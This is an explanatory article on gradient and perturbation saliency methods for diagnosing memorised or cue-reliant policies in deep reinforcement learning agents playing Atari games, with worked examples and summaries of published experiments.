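# Saliency methods for diagnosing memorised policies in deep reinforcement learning

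## Memorised policies and why a high score can hide them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts in an environment, often a video game, and training adjusts its weights so that it collects more reward. Developers mostly judge the trained network, or agent, by its reward, which in a game is the score. A high score shows that the agent does well in the game it trained on, but not how it does so. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, warned that an agent can earn more reward by memorising a policy than by learning to respond to its environment, and that rewards alone then mislead the developer. They proposed to detect such agents with saliency maps, which are images that show how much each input pixel or region influences a chosen output of the network.

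### An agent that plays from pixels

Most of the experiments use games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, run in a software platform called the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). At each step the agent receives an observation (the screen) and picks an action (a joystick move or a button press), and the game returns a reward, usually the change in score. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each action. The value of a state is the total future reward expected if the agent follows its policy from there, with later rewards counting for less. A Q-value is the same expected total if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows its policy.

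A single frame does not show which way a ball is travelling, so agents usually receive a stack of recent frames. EnvPool, a library that simulates Atari games, supplies four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels by default. A convolutional network processes the stack. Its early layers slide small learned filters across the image and register where each one matches, and later layers combine those matches into the outputs.

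The agents come from two families. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Later variants fix particular faults. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) addresses overestimated Q-values.

An actor-critic agent, such as one trained with A3C or PPO, has an actor that outputs action probabilities and a critic that estimates the value of the current state. Training uses the critic's estimate as a baseline, making an action more likely when its return is higher than that estimate. Researchers can draw a saliency map for either output, and *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) shows both, with the policy in blue and the value in red.

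### Responsive and memorised policies

A responsive policy changes its actions appropriately when the task-relevant state changes, including in states the agent did not meet in training. In Breakout, where the player bats a ball against a wall of bricks, a responsive agent moves its paddle to where the ball will land, even after a bounce it has never seen. A memorised policy earns reward by repeating what worked in training and fails when the environment changes in ways a responsive policy would handle. Memorised policies take four forms.

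In a *fixed action sequence*, each action depends only on the time step, as in an open-loop controller. The simplest example is the Const baseline in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which repeats one action for a whole episode regardless of what is on the screen. A more complex example would be a recorded list of joystick moves that happens to win a game of Pong.

A *lookup policy* has a good action for each screen seen in training but no rule that carries over to new ones. An agent trained on ten mazes might take the right turn at every junction in those ten but wander in an eleventh.

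An agent with a *narrow habit* responds only to events in a small part of the environment. Rosynski and colleagues found such an agent in Seaquest, a game where a submarine shoots fish and picks up divers. The agent stayed at one depth and fired left or right when something appeared there.

*Cue reliance* means that the agent acts on a feature that went with reward in training but does not cause it, such as a timer or a score display. A less obvious cue is the opponent's paddle in Pong. The computer moves this paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe earlier work in which Pong agents depended on that paddle and played worse once the experimenters hid it or changed how it moved.

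These forms overlap. The Seaquest agent is fully responsive within the strip of water it stays in, and a lookup policy given the same screens in the same order will output the same actions as a fixed action sequence.

An agent's ability to replay a fixed sequence of actions depends on its network. A feedforward network computes its output from the current input alone, so it gives the same action probabilities whenever the input is the same. It can replay a sequence only if something on the screen indicates how much time has passed. A recurrent network keeps an internal state from step to step, so it can count steps without such a cue.

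Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*. In their task, the agent watched two flashes 10 to 100 frames apart, then had to wait for the same interval before moving its gaze to a target. The recurrent agent was almost perfect, even on intervals it had not trained on. Its internal activity rose steadily between the flashes and fell at the same rate afterwards, in effect acting as a counter.

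The feedforward agent should have had no way to do this, but it also learned the task, more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along a stereotyped path and used its gaze position on that path to tell how much time had passed. So an agent can create an on-screen clock through its own movements, even without a displayed timer. More recently, *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) describes time-keeping inside recurrent agents trained to mark off fixed intervals of two to five video frames.

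A feedforward agent has to use the pixels to track its place in a memorised action sequence, so a saliency map could in principle highlight the cues it relies on. A recurrent agent can keep count in its internal state instead, in which case there may be nothing on the current screen for the map to highlight.

### Determinism and the Brute

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that in almost all its games the emulator starts from the same state every time, and a given sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. A memorised sequence of actions can therefore score as well as a policy that responds to the screen. Watching more runs does little to distinguish the two, because a responsive agent that always takes its top-rated action also plays the same game every time.

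To show how well pure memorisation can perform, Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every history of play it has visited as a branch of a tree, along with the rewards that followed. Because the game is deterministic, one visit to a branch is enough to determine its rewards exactly. The Brute works backwards through the tree to find the best branch so far, then replays it, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one. It does not represent objects such as balls or enemies, and it cannot treat two similar screens alike.

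Machado and colleagues ran it alongside DQN for 50 million frames on five games and averaged the scores over the last 100 episodes. They then repeated the experiment with a remedy called *sticky actions*. In their setup, at every frame, the game had a 0.25 probability of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
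|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored roughly twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lower on the other three, by a wide margin on Freeway. In an earlier report that used a different evaluation protocol, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Sticky actions cut the Brute's score by 62% to 100%, while DQN's score fell by 11% on Asterix and changed by about 3% or less on the other games.

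The sticky scores in the DQN columns come from agents that also trained with sticky actions. They show that DQN as an algorithm does not need determinism in these games, but they do not show that a particular DQN agent trained in the deterministic version was responsive. Machado and colleagues saw lower scores under sticky actions for both DQN and a second learning method in only three of the 60 games, including Breakout and Pong, which are often used in saliency experiments.

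### What sticky actions catch

A repeated action disrupts a memorised sequence only when the agent was due to change action. Each change takes effect on time with probability 0.75, so a sequence with 20 changes runs intact with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

However, the delays that sticky actions cause are usually short. The chance that a change of action arrives exactly k frames late is 0.75 × 0.25^k, which gives an average delay of a third of a frame. Over 20 changes, the delays add up to about seven frames, or a ninth of a second at Atari's 60 frames per second. A sequence that depends on exact timing will fail, but one that can tolerate small delays may still score, so a good result under sticky actions does not quite rule out even a fixed sequence.

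Other remedies are weaker against this kind of agent. Some researchers start each episode with a random number of idle steps, or from a random point in a human's game. Machado and colleagues note that the game is still deterministic after the start and that Brute-like methods still do well. Idle steps have no effect in Freeway.

Published agents were not necessarily trained with sticky actions. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a widely used version of the Atari environments, lists the repeat probability as 25% in environments labelled v0 and v5 and zero in those labelled v4. EnvPool leaves sticky actions off by default. Rosynski and colleagues used Breakout-v0 and Seaquest-v0, so going by the Farama Foundation's documentation, their agents probably trained with sticky actions. One of them still settled at a single depth in Seaquest.

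Sticky actions disturb the timing of the agent's moves but don't change the layout of the game or the correlations in it. An agent that shoots whatever appears at its own depth is reacting to the screen, so a delay of a frame or two makes little difference to it. An agent can also keep relying on a cue such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, which follows the ball whether or not the player's actions stick.

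### Held-out levels

There is direct evidence that lookup policies can survive too. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained actor-critic agents on small grid mazes where they collected good objects and avoided bad ones, for a maximum reward of 2.1 per episode. They then tested the agents on mazes kept out of training, a check for memorisation that is standard in the rest of machine learning but was unusual in reinforcement learning at the time. On the simplest mazes, the three best convolutional agents in each condition averaged as follows:

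| Training mazes | Reward on training mazes | Reward on unseen mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The training score is the same in every row, so that column alone does not show which agent learned to play and which memorised ten mazes.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each object in the training mazes an even chance of having its reward reversed. The rewards then stayed fixed for that maze, so agents could do well only by memorising them. With 1,000 such mazes, the agents still scored 2.0 in training, but −0.1 on unseen mazes. Agents that had overfitted badly kept their high scores on the training mazes when tested with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. Agents trained with these measures also fitted the random rewards almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sticky action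 shifts the state only slightly and that convolutional networks tolerate such shifts without special training. Small shifts also matter less in a grid maze, because an agent moved one cell off its route is probably in a cell it also visited in training. The result might differ in a game where a single mistimed jump is penalised.

The number of training levels an agent needs varies a great deal. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, defined the generalisation gap as the average total reward over training seeds minus the average over test seeds, where a seed fixes the starting state. They used 100 test seeds throughout. In Thrower, a simulated arm that throws a ball at a box, the average test reward was −101 after training on one seed, −53 after five and −50 after 100, so most of the improvement came from the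 first five seeds. When they put five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one was the target, a gap remained even with 100 training seeds. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, they saw clear overfitting when the agent received images but none when it received four numbers describing the cart and pole.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which also introduced the platform game CoinRun, reports a sizeable gap between training and test performance even after training on 20,000 random mazes. The agent saw only a nine-by-nine patch of each maze at a time, so it needed memory to find its way, and memory may make memorising easier. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) added a recurrent unit to agents trained on 200 levels. They did worse in two games, Maze and Jumper, and were unaffected in a third, Miner. The paper interprets the declines as overfitting.

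An agent can also pass a test on held-out levels by relying on a cue that correlates with reward. If the same generator produces the training and test levels, the correlation holds in both. To expose the agent's reliance on the cue, testers have to break that correlation. Blüml and colleagues did this for Atari by overwriting the console's memory while the game ran, mostly in ways that should make the game easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. All their agents had trained with the emulator repeating the previous action with probability 0.25. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every type of agent they tested scored markedly lower on the modified games, while human players coped far better.

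The Pong agents' saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a responsive player, but did not reveal that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Blüml and colleagues conclude that only a change to the game can expose this kind of shortcut.

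## How gradient saliency maps are computed for a game-playing network

Gradient-based saliency maps come from image classification, where researchers want to know which pixels affect a convolutional network's score for a class such as "dog". The same methods work on a game-playing network with few changes, because the agent's Q-values or action probabilities can take the place of the class scores. The methods differ in what they do to the gradient as it passes back through the network to the input pixels, and some of them remove information that matters for spotting a memorised policy.

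### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a model that is easy to read. If a score S is just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image it behaves roughly like one, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The saliency of pixel i is the size of its derivative:

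M(i) = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A pixel scores highly if a small change in its brightness would change S a lot. In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value as the pixel's score.

Backpropagation, which computes how the error would change with each weight during training, can also compute these derivatives. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the input pixels. It starts with a signal of 1 at the chosen output and 0 at the others. As the signal moves backward, each connection multiplies it by the connection's weight, and each unit adds up the signals from the units it feeds. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every pixel.

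Most hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the backward pass, a ReLU passes the gradient through unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise.

A network with three inputs is enough to show the arithmetic:

x = (1, 1, 1)

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃) = 2

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂ = −1

Both hidden units are on. The input x₁ reaches y only through h₁, so its derivative is 3 × 2 = 6. The input x₂ reaches y through both units, which gives 3 × (−1) + (−2) × 1 = −5. For x₃ the derivative is −2 × 1 = −2. The gradient is therefore (6, −5, −2).

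These numbers describe only small changes. Suppose x₁ is 0 and the other inputs are still 1. Then h₁ is off and the derivative for x₁ is zero, yet raising x₁ to 1 would raise y from −4 to −1. Similarly, on a game screen, slightly brightening an empty patch of water may not change the output, even though an enemy appearing there would. So a zero in the plain gradient does not show that the agent would ignore an object there.

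### Guided backpropagation

Plain gradient maps are often noisy. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed guided backpropagation, which produces cleaner maps by changing only how the gradient passes back through the ReLUs. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network or "deconvnet", passed back only positive signals, whether or not the unit had been active in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation passes a signal back only if it is positive and the unit was active.

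| Method | A ReLU passes the signal back if | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the unit was on | (6, −5, −2) |
| Deconvnet | the signal is positive | (6, −3, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | the unit was on and the signal is positive | (6, −3, 0) |

In the example, h₁ receives a signal of 3 and passes it on, while h₂ receives −2 and blocks it. That leaves x₁ at 6. The input x₂ keeps only its path through h₁, which gives it a value of −3, and x₃ drops to zero. The deconvnet gives the same result here because both units are on.

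Springenberg and colleagues wanted to show what raises the output, so they blocked negative signals, which come from units that lower it. They point out that the result is an "imputed" version of the gradient and not a true one, so its values do not predict how the output will change. If x₃ falls from 1 to 0, y rises from −1 to 1. The plain gradient correctly predicts this rise of 2, but the guided map gives x₃ no influence.

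A blank area in a guided map therefore does not prove that the agent ignores that part of the screen. Suppose y is the estimated value of the state and x₃ belongs to an approaching enemy. The estimate drops when the enemy appears, but the guided map can still be blank there. This matters most when diagnosing a narrow habit, because the map's evidence for one is that large parts of the screen are blank. Drawing the plain gradient as well would catch some of these cases, but not those where the relevant unit is off.

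Guided maps can still contain negative values, such as the −3 above, because there is no ReLU between the first layer's weights and the pixels. Rosynski and colleagues draw positive values in green and negative ones in red. A stricter variant in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) requires every link on the path to be positive, including the one to the pixel. It would reduce the example to (6, 0, 0).

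One practical advantage of guided backpropagation for Atari agents is that it doesn't need pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small area. The deconvnet works poorly without them. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) remark on the lack of pooling in deep reinforcement learning networks and suggest that it is left out because two screens that look almost the same can require different actions. In Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the submarine has collected a diver, and therefore whether surfacing will refill its air or lose a life.

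### Grad-CAM

On a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". For an agent, the equivalent would be nearly identical maps for "left" and "right". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method whose maps depend on the class. The method stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, before reaching the pixels.

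A convolutional layer outputs a set of feature maps. Feature map k is a grid Aₖ, in which Aₖ(i, j) records how strongly filter k matched the image at position (i, j). Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average of the output's gradient over all Z positions in the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

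L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Here y is the score of the chosen class before the network turns scores into probabilities. The final ReLU keeps only regions that raise that score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. The software then stretches L to the size of the input and lays it over the image as a heatmap.

The averaging step suits classification, because a cat is evidence for "cat" wherever it appears. In a game, the same object can require opposite actions depending on where it is. Suppose a filter matches the ball in Breakout, and a match to the left of the paddle raises the output for "move left" by 1 while a match to the right lowers it by 1. If there are equally many positions on each side, the gradients average to zero. The ball's feature map gets no weight, and the ball disappears from the heatmap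 even though the action depends entirely on where it is. If three quarters of the positions are to the left, the weight is 0.5, and the heatmap highlights the ball on both sides, including where it makes "move left" less likely.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse, since L has only as many cells as the chosen layer. The standard Atari network has three convolutional layers. Each filter moves across its input with a fixed stride (step size), so a layer's output has (input size − filter size)/stride + 1 cells along each side. The first layer's output has (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 cells along each side.

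| Layer | Filter | Stride | Feature map | Area of screen behind each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 | 8 × 8 pixels |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 | 20 × 20 pixels |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 | 36 × 36 pixels |

When the software stretches the third layer's map to fit the screen, each cell becomes a block of about 12 by 12 pixels. The ball in Breakout is only a pixel or two across at this resolution. A map this coarse cannot separate the diver display in Seaquest from whatever is next to it.

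Stretching the map to fit the screen also shifts its contents outward. The third layer's cells cover areas of the screen whose centres are 8 pixels apart, so the outermost centres lie about 18 pixels from the edge. The stretched map places them 6 pixels from the edge, which can make an object near the border appear up to 12 pixels too far out. For the first layer, the error is at most about two pixels.

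Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. In the image classifiers they used, that layer had a 14 by 14 grid, with four times as many cells as in the standard Atari network. Rosynski and colleagues tried all three layers on one of their Seaquest agents and found that the marked positions became less precise in later layers, which may be partly due to the stretching. They took most of their Grad-CAM maps from the first layer. Its filters respond to small local patterns, so these maps are sharper but show less about how the network combines the patterns into a decision.

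### Guided Grad-CAM and two variants

Guided Grad-CAM combines the fine detail of guided backpropagation with the class-specific heatmap of Grad-CAM. It enlarges the heatmap to the size of the input and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product is zero wherever either map is zero, so it omits anything that either method misses. In Rosynski and colleagues' experiments, Grad-CAM often gave inverted maps, with dark objects and bright surroundings, and the multiplication then erased the objects.

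Rosynski and colleagues added two methods of their own. G1Grad-CAM replaces the true gradient in Grad-CAM's formula for αₖ with the guided signal. G2Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting heatmap by the guided backpropagation map.

| Method | Gradient used for the weights αₖ | Multiplied by the guided map? |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | plain | no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | plain | yes |
| G1Grad-CAM | guided | no |
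| G2Grad-CAM | guided | yes |

The change can flip the sign of a weight. Suppose a filter that matches fish feeds two later units, one contributing +3 to the gradient and the other −4. Grad-CAM gives the filter a weight of −1, which darkens the fish in the map. G1Grad-CAM blocks the −4, so the weight becomes +3 and the fish brighten. This fits Rosynski and colleagues' observation that G1Grad-CAM produced fewer inverted maps. But fish lower the output in this example, so their brightness is not evidence that they raise it.

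### SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LRP

*SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces noise by averaging the maps of n copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εₘ), with each εₘ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

M can be any gradient-based map, including guided backpropagation. Averaging also softens the all-or-nothing behaviour of ReLUs. In the earlier example, where x₁ was 0 and h₁ was off, noise with σ = 0.5 would switch h₁ on in about 19% of copies, giving x₁ an average gradient of about 1.1 instead of zero. However, the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid brightness range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples. The problem may be worse in Atari games with a black background, because a black pixel already has the minimum brightness and about half of its noisy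 copies fall below it.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compare the image x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. The method adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the worked example, with (0, 1, 1) as the baseline, the unit h₁ is off for the first half of the path and on for the second, so x₁ scores 1 × 6 × ½ = 3, which equals the rise in y from −4 to −1. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%.

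The result depends heavily on the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, the black parts of an Atari screen score zero even if the agent uses them. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which studies simulated robot arms, reports better results with the average input as the baseline than with a black image.

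Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself and does not measure how the output would change. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time, sharing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. With aᵢ as the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ as its weight to unit j in the next layer, and R as relevance, the basic rule is:

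Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to constant terms in the network. In the example, the output of −1 splits into 3 for h₁ and −4 for h₂. The 3 then splits into 6 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, and the −4 splits evenly between x₂ and x₃. The inputs therefore receive (6, −5, −2), which sums to −1. The basic rule matches the plain gradient here only because the network has no constant terms and every input is 1; otherwise each derivative would have to be multiplied by its input. Other versions of LRP treat positive and negative contributions differently. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) chose LRP as their main method in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and it needs less computation than perturbation methods, which alter one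 region at a time and rerun the network for each.

### Value and advantage in a dueling network

The obvious output to explain in a classifier is the class it predicted, but an agent may have a Q-value for every action, an estimate of the state's value and a set of action probabilities. The saliency map can look quite different for each.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought gradient maps to deep reinforcement learning while introducing a new kind of Q-network. After the convolutional layers, a dueling network splits into a value stream V, which estimates how good the state is, and an advantage stream A, which estimates how much better each action is than the others. The network then combines them, with n as the number of actions:

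Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (1/n) Σ_b A(s, b)

Wang and colleagues computed the Jacobian of each stream, the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. They show the maps at two moments in the racing game Enduro. The value stream's map highlights the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream's map is faint when the road ahead is clear and strong when a car is directly in front and steering matters.

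The state value V is the same for every action, so it has no effect on which action has the highest Q-value. Wang and colleagues note that the advantage stream alone is enough to choose an action. If a value map highlights the score display, it can show that the agent uses the score to predict reward, but evidence that the agent acts on the score has to come from the advantage stream.

If a pixel adds the same amount to A(s, a) for every action, the formula cancels that amount when it subtracts the average over actions, so the Q-values and the choice of action stay the same. A map of the advantage stream's raw output would still highlight that pixel. Differentiating A(s, a) minus its average over actions avoids this.

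An ordinary DQN has no separate value and advantage streams, so a saliency map of one Q-value mixes a pixel's influence on the estimated value of the state with its influence on the choice of action. A pixel that raises every Q-value equally will be bright in this map, even though it doesn't change which action the agent prefers. A map of the difference between two actions' Q-values better shows which pixels lead the agent to prefer one over the other.

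Zahavy and colleagues made early use of Jacobian saliency maps for a DQN. They collected 120,000 game states and plotted each as a point, placing states close together if they produced similar activations in the 512 units of the network's last hidden layer. Clicking a point showed the game screen overlaid with its saliency map. The saliency maps helped them interpret groups of states they had found by other means.

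### Actor and critic

*Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) presents saliency maps for both the value and the policy of an agent trained on shooting and health-gathering tasks. In the shooting task, both maps are brightest around the monster, which the paper takes as a sign of reasonable learning. But as with the opponent's paddle in Pong, highlighting a relevant object does not show how the agent uses it.

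The critic's map is straightforward to compute because its output is a single number. The actor raises a difficulty that Q-values do not. Its last step is a softmax, which turns a raw score z for each action, called a logit, into a probability p. The derivative of an action's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p):

| Probability of the action | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
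| 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 |

A saliency map computed from the gradient of an action's probability is faintest when the agent is almost certain of that action, because the gradient is then close to zero for every pixel, including those that made the agent certain.

Rosynski and colleagues got very faint actor maps from their A3C agents. In Breakout, they had to multiply the actor's gradients by 250 to see them, while the critic's were visible without scaling. A near-certain policy would explain a gap of that size, since p(1 − p) is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. The critic's gradients may also be larger because it predicts a sum of future rewards, which can range far more widely than a probability.

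The usual way to avoid the problem is to differentiate the logit. Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores when generating images to represent a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) also defines Jacobian saliency for agents in terms of logits. But the gradient of a logit, like that of a raw advantage, can highlight a pixel that raises all the logits equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two actions' logits equals the log odds of one action over the other, so its gradient shows what shifts the agent from one to the other. This gradient also does not fade as the agent becomes more certain.

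Some researchers combine all the actions into one map. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, use the following score for pixel i, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s:

g(i) = | Σₐ π(a|s) ∂π(a|s)/∂sᵢ |

This score measures how a pixel changes the policy's concentration on its favoured actions, which can differ from how it changes the choice of action. Suppose an agent is evenly split between left and right, and brightening a pixel moves some probability from left to right. The two derivatives are equal and opposite, and both have a weight of 0.5, so the score is zero. The formula can therefore miss a pixel that determines which way the agent goes.

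### Stacked frames

For an agent that takes four frames as input, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation each give a value for every pixel in every frame, and so produce four maps. Adding the maps together can hide what the agent uses. For example, a network may detect motion by subtracting the previous frame from the latest one. A pixel's derivatives in the two frames are then equal and opposite, so they sum to zero. Taking the largest absolute value across frames, as Simonyan and colleagues do across colours, prevents this cancellation but discards the derivative's sign and which frame it came from.

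Rosynski and colleagues mostly show the gradient for the latest frame. The resulting map is easy to read because each highlight lines up with an object on the current screen, but it leaves out anything the agent takes from the older frames. For their DQN-type agent in Breakout, they also showed the gradients for the three earlier frames and found positive gradients where the ball had been in each.

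Grad-CAM produces one map for the whole stack of input frames, because the first convolutional layer merges them. In Breakout, Rosynski and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps show the ball's recent path as a trail. This indicates that earlier positions influence the output, but a reader can match a highlight to a particular frame only by knowing where the ball was at the time.

With a recurrent agent, the backward pass can also continue through the network's internal state to earlier steps. Rosynski and colleagues drew a saliency map this way for a screen nine frames back. A map of the current screen alone does not show how earlier screens influenced the output through the internal state.

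### Scaling the map

Raw gradients have no natural brightness, so the software has to scale them for display. One option, used by Xing and colleagues, is to divide each frame's map by its own largest value. Every frame then has at least one pixel at full brightness, however small its gradients are. If the largest gradient is 0.2 in one frame and 0.002 in the next, the two maps look equally strong.

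The alternative is to divide by the largest value in the whole video, which preserves the difference between frames. Rosynski and colleagues tried both methods with guided backpropagation. Scaling per frame made the highlights flash, while scaling over the video gave smoother transitions. They also found that scaling over the video made less familiar states easier to pick out, since the gradients there were weaker, and worked better for comparing the value and advantage streams.

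Scaling actor maps over a whole video makes frames where the agent gives one action nearly all the probability look almost blank next to frames where it spreads the probability over several actions, even if the same objects drive its choice in both.

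## Atari agents given the answer in hint pixels

To check whether a saliency map leads to the right diagnosis, researchers need an agent whose policy they already understand. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, by Sam Greydanus and three colleagues at Oregon State University, describes a way to make one. The team added hint pixels showing the correct move to the screen, trained some agents to copy that move, and checked whether the saliency maps highlighted those pixels.

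### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues made their maps with perturbation saliency, which scores each region of the screen by how much changing that region changes the output. They chose it over gradients because they found gradient maps hard to interpret. A gradient treats every pixel separately, so the change it describes often produces an image that doesn't look like a real game screen.

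The simplest perturbation is to cover the region with a grey square. However, the square adds colour and edges of its own, and might, for example, make an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. To remove information while adding as little as possible, Greydanus and colleagues blur the region:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the latest frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a mask with values between 0 and 1, shaped like a Gaussian centred on pixel (i, j), with a standard deviation of 5 pixels on an 80 by 80 frame. If the blurred area contains the ball in Pong, the blur spreads the ball out and gives the network less precise information about its position.

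The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the actor's logits:

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ ( zₐ − z′ₐ )²

where zₐ is the logit of action a for the original frame and z′ₐ is its logit after the blur. Using logits gave sharper maps than using probabilities. For the critic, the score is half the squared change in the value estimate.

Computing a score for every pixel would take 6,400 runs of the network per frame. Greydanus and colleagues sampled every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen. The mask is wider than the gaps between the sampled points, so it still covers small objects that lie between them.

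The change in the logits approximates a derivative in the direction of the blur. The paper hypothesises that its maps are easier to read because a blur is a meaningful change to the image.

The score has some blind spots. As with the plain gradient, a zero for empty water in Seaquest does not mean that the agent would ignore an enemy there, because blurring a uniform patch changes nothing. Squaring removes the sign, so the map does not show whether an object made the chosen action more or less likely. Like the gradient of a logit, the score also counts changes that do not affect behaviour. Suppose an agent's logits for three actions are (2, 1, 0):

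| Logits after the blur | Score | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 | The preferred action changes |
| (3, 2, 1) | 1.5 | None, since all the logits rise equally |

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found signs of a related problem in DQN agents. The maps depended surprisingly little on the weights of the output layer, which most directly affects the agent's decision. That dependence rose sharply when they scored only the chosen action.

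### Overfit and control agents

Greydanus and colleagues took a strong trained agent, the "expert", for each of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They added hint pixels at the top of every frame, with one position for each possible action, and lit up the position for the expert's most probable action. They then trained new agents by supervised learning to predict the expert's policy from these frames.

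The "overfit" agents received true hints. The control agents saw hint pixels in the same place, but with random values, so they had to use the ball, the paddle and other features of the game. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent's average score was at or above the human baseline.

Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, which is unsurprising because both were copying the same expert. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the overfit agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels. Greydanus (2017) calls the overfit agents' strategy "cheating" in a blog post about the work.

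The control agents help rule out the possibility that the maps could have marked the hint pixels simply because they were bright and isolated. In the same paper, the researchers also read a Pong agent's map as a sign that the agent had learned a fixed winning shot, but they had no known answer to check that interpretation against.

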